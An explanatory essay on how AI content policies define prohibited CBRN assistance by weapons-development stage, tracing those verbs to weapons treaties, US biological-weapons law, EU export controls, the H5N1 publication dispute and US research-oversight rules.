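# Weapons Development Stages as Dividing Lines in AI Content Policies

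## The stages of weapons development and what a content policy does with them

Companies that offer AI models to the public have content policies, which are published rules on what an AI system may say or what people may use it for. These policies forbid using the models to build weapons, and treat chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons as the gravest case. A ban on "weapons" alone would leave it unclear what is covered, because much of the science behind CBRN weapons is also used in medicine, farming and energy. Many developers therefore define what is forbidden with verbs for the stages of a weapons programme: to acquire an agent (the germ, poison or radioactive material that does the harm), produce it, enhance it, weaponize it and deliver it.

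Developers usually restrict chatbot answers about weapons by the stage of development they would help with, not by topic. A medical student who asks how botulinum toxin paralyses a muscle will normally get an answer. Pharmacology textbooks explain the mechanism, and doctors inject tiny doses of the toxin to treat muscle spasms. Someone who asks how to obtain or make the toxin should normally get a refusal, because the answer would bring them a step closer to having it. A filter that looked only for the toxin's name would have to block both requests or allow both.

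### Six stages, and the names OpenAI gives them

In *Anticipating Biological Risk*, a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Batalis (2024) divides the development of biological weapons into a phase on paper followed by a phase in the laboratory.

Planning, the phase on paper, starts with an idea, which can be as vague as deciding to pursue a biological weapon or as specific as choosing the agent and the target, and continues with collecting the information for a step-by-step plan. Acquisition means obtaining the agent, its ingredients (precursors) or the equipment. Production means making or growing the agent in quantity. Weaponization turns the agent into a form usable as a weapon, for instance by stabilising it or loading it into a device that disperses it. Delivery is the release of the weapon against a target.

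Enhancement means changing an agent so that it does more harm, spreads more easily or resists detection or treatment, and it is harder to assign to a single stage. Batalis treats it as optional design work within planning, since an attacker can also use an unmodified agent. But anyone who designs such a change must then carry it out in the lab, so enhancement can occur at almost any stage before delivery.

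OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), a study of whether a chatbot helps people plan a biological attack, uses five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, uses a shorter list, barring any steps related to "creating, obtaining, magnifying, or deploying" CBRN weapons.

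| Stage | OpenAI's 2024 study | OpenAI's *Model Spec* | How well the names fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Ideation | No verb | Partly. Ideation suggests the choice of a weapon; collecting a plan has no name of its own |
| Acquisition | Acquisition | Obtaining | Loosely. OpenAI's sample task for this stage also included making the agent |
| Production | Magnification | Creating, magnifying | Well for living agents, which a person can grow from a small sample; less well for chemicals |
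| Enhancement | No name | No verb | No match |
| Weaponization | Formulation | No verb of its own, though "creating" a weapon may cover it | Nearest match. Formulation suggests preparing the agent and leaves the device unclear |
| Delivery | Release | Deploying | Well |

The study's text names the five stages without defining them, so the matches rest partly on the ordinary meaning of the words. The loosest match is acquisition. OpenAI's published sample task for that stage asked for a method of making a live virus in the laboratory and a way to get the equipment and supplies. Most people would call that production. It makes more sense if acquisition means getting a first sample by any route, and magnification means turning a little into a lot. This reading fits an example in the *Model Spec* in which a user imagines having a sample of a pathogen too small to infect a person reliably and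 asks how to create enough. OpenAI labels the request "amplification".

A policy can prohibit a stage of weapons development without naming it. OpenAI lists its four verbs as examples of a wider ban on "detailed, actionable steps" for activities that could harm people, so the ban would still cover a request for how to make a germ resist treatment. A reader who took the verbs for a complete list would wrongly conclude that OpenAI allows enhancement, which is one reason to read the rest of the sentence as closely as the verbs.

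The stages also don't always happen in order. Batalis warns that the steps can repeat, run backwards or change places, and that a failed experiment often sends people back to find another protocol or order different materials. A stage is best understood as a label for the work that an answer would help with, and a developer can't infer from it how far the person asking has got.

### Dual use and uplift

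Knowledge or equipment is dual use when it serves both peaceful and hostile purposes. This is normal in biology. Batalis points out that a malicious actor and a legitimate scientist need much of the same information, because "the underlying scientific processes are the same regardless of the intended use." Both have to find a protocol, buy supplies and grow something. A researcher who modifies a virus to design a vaccine may use the same techniques that an attacker would use to make it more harmful.

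Uplift is the ability a person gains from an AI system beyond what they would have without it. If a search engine can find the same information in a minute, the chatbot has added little, even if its answer looks alarming.

OpenAI built its 2024 study around that comparison. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Everyone attempted one written task for each of the five stages, and experts scored the answers on a ten-point scale without knowing which participants had used the model. Access to GPT-4 raised mean accuracy by 0.88 points among the biologists and by 0.25 among the students. Neither difference was statistically significant, and with 25 people in each arm the study could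 have detected only very large effects. The two figures are also not directly comparable, because the biologists used a special version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions. GPT-4 is long out of date, so these results don't show how much current models add, but the study's design is still a useful example of what has to be measured to support a claim of uplift.

Fortune (2025) reported that by June 2025 OpenAI had come to fear that its upcoming models would soon provide "novice uplift", meaning help that lets people with little scientific training do what used to require an expert. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said he expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the company's high-risk level.

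Uplift gives developers a reason to allow mechanism-level science, which explains how an agent, disease or reaction works without giving instructions for doing anything with it. Textbooks are full of it, so a chatbot that repeats it adds little. But availability alone can't justify allowing this science while banning protocols, since OpenAI also found step-by-step methods and troubleshooting tips "just a quick internet search away", and suspected that lack of laboratory access and expertise limits people more than lack of information does. A better reason to ban protocols is that a capable model can fit a plan to the user's situation, correct mistakes and work out why an experiment failed, which a static page cannot do. This help partly substitutes for the expertise that OpenAI thought was scarce.

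### What a policy can ask of a request

Developers can sort requests about CBRN weapons with three questions, alone or in combination:

- Which stage would the answer serve?
- How detailed would the answer be?
- Is a legitimate use likely?

Judging requests by stage alone gives poor results. A clinic manager who wants to order botulinum toxin for patients seems to be asking about acquisition. So does a laboratory technician who wants to know whether holding a certain virus requires a licence. In one of the permitted examples in the *Model Spec*, a user asks whether the Ebola virus falls under the US Select Agents program, the federal scheme that controls who may possess the most dangerous pathogens. OpenAI wants the model to say yes and name the tier. This question also bears on acquisition, but the answer is a public fact that honest laboratories need.

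An explanation becomes a set of instructions when it includes operational detail, which is information specific enough to act on, such as a protocol, a supplier route or help fixing a failed experiment. OpenAI illustrates the distinction with methamphetamine. The model may describe the drug's chemical components, dangers and legal status in general terms, but may not give quantities, temperatures or durations, even for a historical or educational purpose. For dual-use information more broadly, OpenAI asks for "neutral, factual information" without step-by-step instructions, calculations or strategic insights that could make harm more likely.

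A chatbot can only estimate whether a legitimate use is likely. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, the deciding factor is purpose rather than technology, according to *The INTENT Framework* (2025) from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit. But a chatbot has little evidence of purpose beyond the user's words. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) concedes that a model rarely has information about the user's full situation, intent or later use of an answer. Checking is possible in principle, but Batalis says it involves confirming who the customer is, whether they have the right credentials and whether they have a valid need, all of which can be difficult, slow and expensive. So a rule for a public chatbot usually has to be based on the request rather than the person, and on how many of the people who might plausibly send that request have a good reason to.

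Sometimes all the answers are reasons to refuse. The user with the tiny sample is asking about production, a useful reply would be a protocol, and the remark about infecting a person makes it hard to read the request as innocent. OpenAI wants a flat refusal in this case.

The stage of weapons development, the level of detail and the likelihood of legitimate use can support different answers to the same request. For example, a vaccine researcher might ask why her virus keeps dying in culture. Her question serves production and needs a detailed answer, but it very likely has a legitimate use. A model that gives her the steps she needs would also give them to anyone who told the same story, and neutral facts alone would not be enough. No definition of the stages resolves this, so developers have to judge which error is worse. Batalis would accept some limits, for example on what chatbots tell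 people about historical bioweapons attacks, even though these would affect biosafety researchers. She is warier of restricting specialised biological design software, where the same capability is both useful and dangerous. She also expects developers with different tolerances for risk to settle on different topics and levels of detail. She notes that, as of October 2024, no standard guidelines for assessing AI models defined what counts as a biological risk.

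### Who or what each document governs

Developers put their rules into several kinds of document, and the same verb does a different job in each.

A usage policy binds users. OpenAI's *Usage Policies* prohibits customers from using the company's services for "weapons development, procurement, or use", whether the weapons are conventional or CBRN. That wording has been in effect since at least 29 October 2025. A user who breaks the rule can lose access, and can appeal. The rule concerns conduct, so a person who collected only textbook explanations in order to build a weapon would break it, even if every answer was harmless.

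A model specification describes how the developer wants the model to answer. OpenAI gives its rule against weapons instructions "root" authority, the highest level, so neither a user nor a business building on the model can switch it off. OpenAI writes the specification to run up to about three months ahead of its models' behavior, and acknowledges that models in public use do not yet fully match it. The company also revises it often. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* announced a new version on 18 August 2026 and listed changes that included some on teenagers and false premises but none on weapons.

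A classifier is a separate automated model that reads requests or answers and blocks those that fall into a defined category. Its rules have to be concrete enough for a machine to apply across a vast number of conversations, and they will block some harmless requests, which are called false positives. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* lists training the company's models to handle dual-use requests separately from building systems for detection, monitoring and enforcement. These are distinct pieces of engineering, and their results can conflict. A toxicologist may ask a question that breaks no usage policy and that the model should answer under the specification, but a classifier may still block it. Her complaint would then be about the classifier's category, which the usage policy may not describe.

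## Arms-control treaties and export controls: the source of the verbs and of the exemption for science

Diplomats and legislators were describing weapons programmes with lists of verbs decades before anyone wrote a content policy for a chatbot. Several of those verbs, such as "develop", "produce", "acquire" and "use", now appear in AI rules. Export-control officials later had to restrict information that helps people make weapons without requiring a licence for ordinary science, which is much closer to the problem AI developers face.

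### The verbs in four legal texts

The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans germ and toxin weapons, opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and entered into force on 26 March 1975, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. In Article I, member states undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain such weapons. The article does not list use. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already prohibited use, but nothing else, and the Convention supplemented it. In 1996 the member states declared that any use would in effect violate Article I too.

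The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, has nearly the same verbs in Article I. It also bans using the weapons, making military preparations to use them, and helping anyone else do what the treaty forbids.

Both treaties bind governments. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* addresses "non-state actors", meaning individuals and groups who act without a state's authority. Every state must refuse them any support in developing, acquiring, manufacturing, possessing, transporting, transferring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Every state must also outlaw those acts, as well as assisting in them, financing them or taking part as an accomplice.

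The United States had already passed such a law for biological weapons. The *Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989* (1990) created section 175 of title 18 of the US Code, the federal criminal code. The section sets a maximum sentence of life in prison for anyone who knowingly develops, produces, stockpiles, transfers, acquires, retains or possesses a biological agent, toxin or delivery system for use as a weapon. *Prohibitions with respect to biological weapons* (2022), a copy of the section on the legal-information site Justia, has the same seven verbs, followed by attempts, threats and conspiracies, which Congress added in 1996.

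| Stage | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention | Resolution 1540 | 18 U.S.C. 175 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning through to prototype | Develop | Develop | Develop | Develop |
| Acquisition | Acquire | Acquire | Acquire | Acquire |
| Production | Produce | Produce | Manufacture | Produce |
| Enhancement | No verb | No verb | No verb | No verb |
| Weaponization | No verb, but Article I also covers weapons and equipment | No verb, but munitions and devices count as chemical weapons | No verb | No verb, but the offence also covers delivery systems |
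| Delivery | No verb in Article I | Use, prepare to use | Use | No verb; "for use as a weapon" describes the purpose |
| Keeping and moving | Stockpile, retain; transfer (Article III) | Stockpile, retain, transfer | Possess, transport, transfer | Stockpile, retain, possess, transfer |
| Helping others | Assist, encourage, induce (Article III) | Assist, encourage, induce | Support, assist, finance | Assist a foreign state or organization |

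Each of these verbs is a separate way to break the law, not a step in a sequence. The Security Council's resolution lists "develop" first and "manufacture" third in one paragraph, then "manufacture" first and "develop" fourth in the next. Under American law, someone who buys a toxin to use as a weapon commits the offence at the moment of purchase, however far they are from releasing it. The idea that the acts form a sequence, with some nearer to an attack than others, comes from analysts who studied how an attack would unfold.

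The legal drafters also did not use "enhance" or "weaponize". They covered weaponization through the object of the verb, so a person who builds a device for spreading germs "produces" a "delivery system". Enhancement isn't a separate offence in any of the four texts, though developing an enhanced germ as a weapon is plainly developing a weapon. The word "enhance" came into AI policies mainly from rules on research that makes pathogens more dangerous.

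Matching terms may still have different definitions. The Security Council resolution defines "means of delivery" as missiles, rockets and other unmanned systems specially designed for the purpose. Congress defined a delivery system as any device specifically designed to disseminate an agent, or any "vector", meaning a living organism that can carry the agent to a host. An infected insect is therefore a delivery system under American law, but it would not easily fit the resolution's definition.

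None of the four texts covers radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. An AI developer who applies a single list of verbs to all "CBRN" weapons is therefore extending the older law to radiological weapons.

### Why the Biological Weapons Convention does not name research

The verbs in Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention start with "develop". A British draft of 1969 would have started the prohibition earlier, with research aimed at producing banned agents, but the negotiators dropped that part.

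Legal scholars usually say the Biological Weapons Convention does not ban research because hostile and defensive research are hard to tell apart, since both have to study how a disease infects people. A ban would have needed inspectors who could judge researchers' intentions, and the treaty has no inspectors. Scholars also say governments wanted to keep doing peaceful research. Article I makes an exception for "prophylactic" and "protective" purposes, which means vaccines, treatments and protective equipment, and Article X commits members to exchanging biological knowledge for peaceful ends.

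These reasons concern what a state can check and what it wants to preserve. They don't imply that research is harmless. The treaty doesn't define when research becomes development, but a government could not escape Article I by calling its weapons design "research".

Congress took a similar line when it wrote the treaty into American law. It declared that nothing in the 1990 act "is intended to restrain or restrict peaceful scientific research or development". The exception covered peaceful development as well as research, so it depended more on the purpose of the work than on its stage.

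### The general purpose criterion

The Biological Weapons Convention uses what lawyers call the general purpose criterion. Article I forbids states to hold agents of types or in quantities "that have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A clinic may therefore keep botulinum toxin for medical treatment, but the same toxin is banned in a quantity that no peaceful use could justify. The Chemical Weapons Convention applies an equivalent test to toxic chemicals.

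The purpose test lets drafters define agents very broadly. In the 1990 act, a biological agent is any microorganism, virus or infectious substance capable of causing disease in a living organism, harm to the environment, or the "deterioration of food". Read literally, this definition includes the mould on a loaf of bread, but the baker doesn't break the law because the mould isn't "for use as a weapon". Unlike a fixed list, a broad definition combined with a purpose test also covers agents that nobody has discovered or invented yet.

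Prosecutors have to infer purpose, and quantity is one of the better clues. The 1990 act let the Attorney General obtain a warrant to seize material "of a type or in a quantity" that had no apparent peaceful justification under the circumstances. The owner was then entitled to a hearing, where the government had to show its case was more likely true than not. The owner could defend the material by proving that its purpose was peaceful and its type and quantity were reasonable.

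Congress tightened the criminal law in 2001. It rewrote the definition of "for use as a weapon", according to the amendment notes in a copy of the code's 2013 edition kept by ASPR (2013), the US health department's preparedness office. The definition had excluded peaceful purposes, and Congress changed it to include holding an agent for anything "other than" a peaceful purpose. It also added "bona fide research" to the purposes that count as peaceful. *Biological and Chemical Weapons*, the Congressional Research Service's guide for legislators, accordingly treats research as an exemption from the whole section.

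The same amendments made failing the type-and-quantity test a separate crime. The text published by GovInfo, the US government's document service, prohibits knowingly possessing an agent of a type or in a quantity that a peaceful purpose doesn't reasonably justify. Prosecutors no longer need to prove that the person planned an attack. Counsel Stack's copy of the section, *Prohibitions with respect to biological weapons*, excludes agents in their natural environment that nobody has cultivated, collected or extracted, so a farmer doesn't commit this offence just because the farm's soil contains a dangerous bacterium.

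### How export controls separate technology from science

The treaties and the criminal statute mostly concern things that people make, hold or release. An AI model supplies information, so export controls are a better comparison. They require a company or university to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or knowledge abroad.

The EU lists controlled dual-use items in Annex I to Regulation 2021/821. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) replaced that annex in November 2025. Another replacement takes effect on 20 November 2026, according to *Check your material master*, a notice from the customs software company AEB. The additions it lists concern chip-making, special materials, information security and aircraft engines. The notice also mentions updates to some technical definitions, but no new approach to research.

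Under the 2025 annex, "technology" means specific information that is necessary for the "development", "production" or "use" of goods. These are familiar words from the treaties, but the Commission gives them industrial meanings:

- Development covers every phase before serial production, including design research, prototypes and pilot production.
- Production covers manufacture, assembly, inspection, testing and the other phases of making something.
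- Use means installing, operating, maintaining, repairing, overhauling and refurbishing the goods. It has nothing to do with attacking anyone.

In an arms-control treaty, "use" means the final stage of a weapons programme, while in an export control list it may mean servicing a machine. Anyone who traces an AI policy's wording to "development, production and use" therefore has to specify whether they mean the treaties or the export controls.

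For most categories, the Commission controls only technology that is "required", which means the portion "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the performance that put the goods on the list. The nuclear category is stricter and covers technology "directly associated" with the listed goods. In both cases, the technology remains controlled even if it also works for unlisted goods, so a company still needs a licence to export a controlled technique that is also useful in a brewery.

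Technology can be technical data, such as plans, formulae and manuals, or technical assistance, such as instruction, training, working knowledge and consulting. A similar distinction later appeared in AI policy. A chatbot that prints a protocol supplies something like technical data, while working out why the user's last attempt failed is closer to consulting.

The Commission exempts information "in the public domain" and "basic scientific research" from the controls on both nuclear and non-nuclear technology transfers. Information is in the public domain if it has been made available without restrictions on its further dissemination. Basic scientific research is "experimental or theoretical work undertaken principally to acquire new knowledge" of fundamental principles or observable facts, and "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective".

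*Commission Recommendation (EU) 2021/1700* (2021) advises universities on how to apply these rules and explains why much research needs no licence. Some research is unrelated to anything on the control list, and some involves a listed item but doesn't supply the technology responsible for the controlled performance. The exemptions matter only for the remaining research.

This order matters for the comparison with chatbots. Suppose a pharmacologist in Rotterdam emails a student in Canada an explanation of how a listed toxin paralyses muscle. Email counts as a means of export, as does a description over the telephone. But the explanation isn't "technology", because it isn't specific information necessary for developing or producing the toxin. Scientific explanations of mechanism mostly fall outside the controls by definition, so they don't need the exemption. If the pharmacologist instead sends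 an unpublished production method from her own laboratory, she has to ask whether her work was basic research.

### One test of the definition: the H5N1 case

In 2012, the Dutch government told Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, that he needed an export licence to publish his research in a scientific journal. His team had made a form of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between mammals.

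The dispute was partly about how to classify a study with two aims. In *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*, CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reports that Fouchier described the work both as basic research and as practically useful for surveillance, vaccines and antiviral drugs. A Dutch official named Heijdra replied that the government had concluded from a detailed analysis of the legislation that the exemption didn't apply. Fouchier said he would never apply for a permit to publish a manuscript, because he didn't want to set a precedent.

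Fouchier soon applied for the permit under protest and received it on 27 April 2012. Erasmus later sued to establish that he had never needed one, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*. Erasmus relied on both exemptions. Fouchier wanted to understand how H5N1 passes between mammals, a question about fundamental principles, and he said his methods were already well known. The court disagreed, holding that making the virus airborne was "a practical goal" and that the study therefore went beyond basic research.

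The court had a reasonable case based on the wording of the definition. A researcher can want to know why a virus spreads and also set out to build one that does, and the second aim is specific and practical. But developing a vaccine is a practical aim too, so, oddly, Fouchier's best argument for the social value of his study also made it look less like basic research. The exemption protects work that is far from any application, good or bad.

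The ruling no longer stands as a precedent. According to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), the District Court of North Holland ruled for the government on 20 September 2013, and the appeal court in Amsterdam annulled that judgment on 15 July 2015. The appeal judges found that there was nothing to decide, since Fouchier had applied for a licence and received it, and they did not endorse his view of basic research. If he had published without a licence, he could have faced up to six years in prison. Charatsis, in *Setting the Publication of «Dual-use Research» Under the Export Authorisation Process*, compared the Dutch and American handling of the affair and concluded that the scope of the exemption is contentious on both sides of the Atlantic.

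This is still the closest legal precedent for an AI developer that answers questions about mechanisms but refuses requests for methods. The Commission, like the developer, is regulating information, and it starts by asking how specific the information is and what it is needed for. The "practical aim" test also gives a plausible result for the H5N1 study. An explanation of why some flu viruses spread through the air more easily than others would count as science, but a plan for making one do so would not.

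The precedent is weaker than it looks, though. The basic-research exemption covers work that produces new knowledge, not a student's questions to a chatbot about existing knowledge. Textbook science can be exported without a licence because it isn't "technology" or because it is already public. The public-domain exemption also permits much more than most AI policies do. A production method in a freely available journal article needs no export licence, but a chatbot that follows OpenAI's *Model Spec* should refuse to give step-by-step instructions for making a biological weapon even if they are already public.

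### From weapons law to AI rules

Some later drafters named the older texts they drew on, so the connection doesn't have to be inferred from the wording. Congress declared that one purpose of the 1990 act was to implement the Biological Weapons Convention. The European Commission names the Chemical Weapons Convention and four international export-control groups as sources of its list.

Meta does something similar in its licence for Llama 4, a family of models it released for download in April 2025. The licence's acceptable use policy forbids using the models for materials or activities subject to the Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1990 or to the US law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. Meta doesn't list the stages of weapons development, but naming the statutes brings in their verbs and, on a sensible reading, their exceptions for peaceful purposes. The policy could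 also be read, less sensibly, as forbidding almost any microbiology, because the 1990 act defines biological agents so broadly that it covers the materials involved. The same clause bans the whole topic of "nuclear industries or applications", which would include the work of a power-station engineer who has no interest in weapons.

The American, European and Californian rules on AI use similar verbs, but it is less certain where those verbs came from. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, required companies to report on powerful "dual-use foundation models". A model could qualify by making it substantially easier for non-experts to "design, synthesize, acquire, or use" CBRN weapons. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

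On the day Biden signed the order, the G7 governments published a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers that also warned about lower barriers to the development, design, acquisition or use of CBRN weapons. Recital 110 of the EU's AI Act, part of the law's explanatory preamble, uses almost the same phrase. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a similar list. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to assess whether their most capable models could help attackers with the "design, development, acquisition, release, distribution, and use" of CBRN weapons or materials. Signing is voluntary, but it is one way for a company to show that it meets its duties under the AI Act, which began to apply to new general-purpose models in August 2025.

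The wording of the EU Code can therefore be traced to another text about AI. It also resembles the Security Council's definition of "related materials", which covers items that could be used for the "design, development, production or use" of weapons. Officials who knew the resolution may have borrowed from it directly, or the likeness may equally be due to the small number of English verbs for making and using a weapon. "Release" and "synthesize" are not among the verbs of the four legal texts and sound more like biosecurity specialists' terms.

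California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk". One form of that risk is a model giving expert-level assistance in the "creation or release" of a CBRN weapon, where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars in damage. The law names only these two stages, leaving out acquisition, but assistance in "creation" is broad enough to include help with getting the ingredients.

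SB 53 also has a version of the public-domain exemption. A risk doesn't count as catastrophic if it comes from information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. Nothing in the wording suggests that the legislators took this from export control, but the reasoning is much the same.

Biden's order used the verbs to pick out models for reporting, and the Code and SB 53 use them to describe risks that a company has to manage. None of these three public instruments specifies which questions a model should answer. A company could comply with SB 53 under a much stricter or looser rule for individual conversations, as long as it dealt with the catastrophic cases. The developers' own policies turn the verbs into limits on what a user can ask for.

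### Judging a weapon and judging a sentence

When a developer moves these verbs into a content policy, the general purpose criterion becomes harder to apply because there is less evidence of purpose. A prosecutor applying section 175 can inspect a laboratory, count containers, read purchase records and question the owner. A model has only the user's own message, perhaps thirty words long.

The type of agent is still fairly easy to judge in a chat, because a user normally has to name or describe it. A model can treat a question about an agent with no common peaceful use more cautiously than one about a vaccine strain. It can consider quantity only if the user mentions it, as in OpenAI's example of the person with a sample too small to infect anyone. Even then the model has only the user's claim to judge, and a person with bad intentions can leave the quantity out. Purpose is the hardest to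 judge, because anyone can type "bona fide research" in a chat, whereas under American law it is a question of fact to be argued with evidence.

Authorities can also enforce the law after someone has bought or made something, and under the seizure provisions of the 1990 act the owner gets a hearing. A model has to answer or refuse before anything has happened, often in seconds, and a user whose innocent question is refused usually can't bring in anyone to vouch for them. This gives developers a good reason to rely on the stage of work and the level of detail, which a model can at least estimate from the text. It also makes their rules sometimes stricter than the law. For example, the treaty allows a vaccine researcher to grow a dangerous virus, but a public chatbot may still refuse to help.

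Export-control officials have part of the same difficulty, since a technical document looks the same whoever receives it. When an exporter applies for authorisation, officials therefore consider the end-user and the intended use, and may then permit the exporter to send knowledge that would otherwise be illegal to export. The nearest equivalent for AI is trusted access, in which a developer vets particular users and gives them a model with fewer restrictions.

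## Research oversight rules: how enhancement became a stage

None of the verbs in the treaties and statutes against weapons means "enhance." The idea of enhancement came from biologists and the agencies that fund them, who were trying to decide which legitimate experiments might produce results that a hostile person could use.

### The Fink report's seven experiments

The National Academies' *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004) is usually called the Fink report, after Gerald Fink, the geneticist who chaired the committee. The committee worried that someone might steal dangerous agents from a laboratory or use published results to create new ones. American law already addressed theft by requiring laboratories to register certain pathogens. But the committee found that no national or international body was responsible for judging, before an experiment began, whether its potential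 for misuse outweighed its benefits.

It proposed that scientists submit seven classes of experiment for review. These were experiments that would:

- make a vaccine ineffective
- make an agent resistant to useful drugs
- make a pathogen more virulent (better able to cause disease), or make a harmless organism virulent
- make a pathogen spread more easily
- change which species a pathogen can infect
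- help an agent escape diagnosis or detection
- enable the weaponization of an agent or toxin

All but the last are enhancement in the sense that AI policies now use. But the committee didn't separate enhancement from weaponization very cleanly. It counted making a pathogen more stable in the environment as weaponization, while later American rules listed stability in the same item as transmissibility.

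Unlike the treaties, which depend on an agent's purpose, the Fink committee's criteria depended on what an experiment would produce, so a vaccine researcher with good motives would still have to report her plans. The committee wanted such experiments reviewed, not banned. A local biosafety committee would weigh the benefits against the danger and pass difficult cases to a national committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Some of the listed changes also occur in nature and have led to pandemics, so scientists have good reason to study them.

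### The H5N1 papers: what to leave out of a text

The Fink committee also recommended an expert advisory board, and the US government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). In autumn 2011 the board reviewed two unpublished manuscripts on H5N1 bird flu. One was Ron Fouchier's study, the subject of the Dutch export dispute, and the other reported similar work by Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin. The experiments were already finished, so the board only had to decide what the papers should contain.

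According to NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011), the board first asked that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out "the methodological and other details that could enable replication". It also asked the researchers to add more about the public health benefits of the work and the safety measures they had taken. The recommendations weren't binding. The government promised to look for a secure way to give the omitted details to people with a legitimate need for them.

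Under the board's unanimous recommendation, the world would learn that H5N1 could adapt to mammals, which had been uncertain, but not how to make it do so. This is close to the distinction AI developers make between mechanism-level science and operational detail. Board members explained their reasoning in an article reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), and called the recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences.

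The World Health Organization (WHO) convened 22 participants in February 2012, including the researchers and representatives of countries where the virus was circulating. They read both the full and the cut versions and concluded that cutting would not work for these papers. The methods were already "widely used in biomedical research", so a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing. Nobody had a practical way to send the details to many laboratories around the world and keep them confidential. The cuts would also have removed data on the genetic changes, which the group agreed would help health authorities watch for dangerous variants.

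The board met again in March 2012 to consider revised manuscripts. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and a 12–6 vote to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. The majority changed course partly because the revised papers did not appear to describe a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. New data, some of it not public, also suggested that the findings would help surveillance, and the majority feared that withholding them would damage cooperation with other countries.

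The six dissenters thought Fouchier's data were "immediately and directly enabling" for someone who wanted to misuse them. They also doubted the benefits, because existing surveillance was poorly equipped to catch such a virus before it spread. Michael Osterholm, a flu expert on the board, complained in a letter that the information presented at the meeting was "one-sided", CTV News reported. He thought the board had heard how valuable the findings would be for surveillance but had not been briefed on how well surveillance worked. In Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, Kawaoka credited the reversal to a better understanding of what the work meant for public health. The health secretary and the NIH director accepted the majority's advice in April.

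The majority still wanted to keep out of print any additional information that would let someone build a virus with both dangerous properties. Its general rule was to support open publication unless the information could be directly misused to pose a significant, near-term risk, or the risk was so great that no benefit could justify it. The near-term part of that rule resembles a test for uplift because it depends on what a reader could do with the text. It is also difficult to apply. Eighteen experts read the same manuscript, met its author, and received a classified briefing, but they still split two to one on how much the paper would enable.

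A published paper gives every reader the same text, which is why the board kept asking for a way to share sensitive findings selectively. AI developers have an advantage over journals because they can offer trusted users different access. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, for example, mentions a Life Sciences Verification Program through which users can apply for adjusted safeguards.

### American policy from 2012 to 2026

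The government published its first policy on "dual use research of concern" the same week as the board's March meeting. Funding agencies had to look for projects that combined one of 15 listed agents or toxins with one of seven effects. If a project raised concern, the agency could ask for changes to the experiment, request cuts to a publication, classify the work or withdraw funding. The government added a policy for research institutions in 2014 and another for potential pandemic pathogens in 2017.

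The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) replaced all three. It divided the research into two categories:

- **Category 1** combined a listed agent or toxin with a listed outcome, as Virginia Tech explained to its researchers.
- **Category 2** covered work that officials could reasonably expect to create, transfer or use a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential. That included making an existing pandemic threat worse and turning a lesser pathogen into one.

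Federal agencies and the researchers' own institutions would oversee both. The government was still regulating the research with a view to preserving its benefits.

The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which directed the White House science office to revise or replace the policy within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order also called for an immediate end to federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research". Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties, and many such experiments are harmless. Harvard Medical School told its scientists that the order superseded implementation of the 2024 policy and that research meeting the order's new definition was paused.

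The White House missed its deadline for the replacement policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist at Rutgers University who had briefly advised NIH on the new rules, told Reason (2025) that the delay was "very disappointing" and had no practical justification. The policy is dated 20 July 2026, and the administration released it on 28 July, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

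The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. The ban covers any project that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of seven outcomes and that could result in significant negative societal consequences, such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals. If a project might meet this definition, an independent body must review it and confirm that it doesn't before an agency can fund it.

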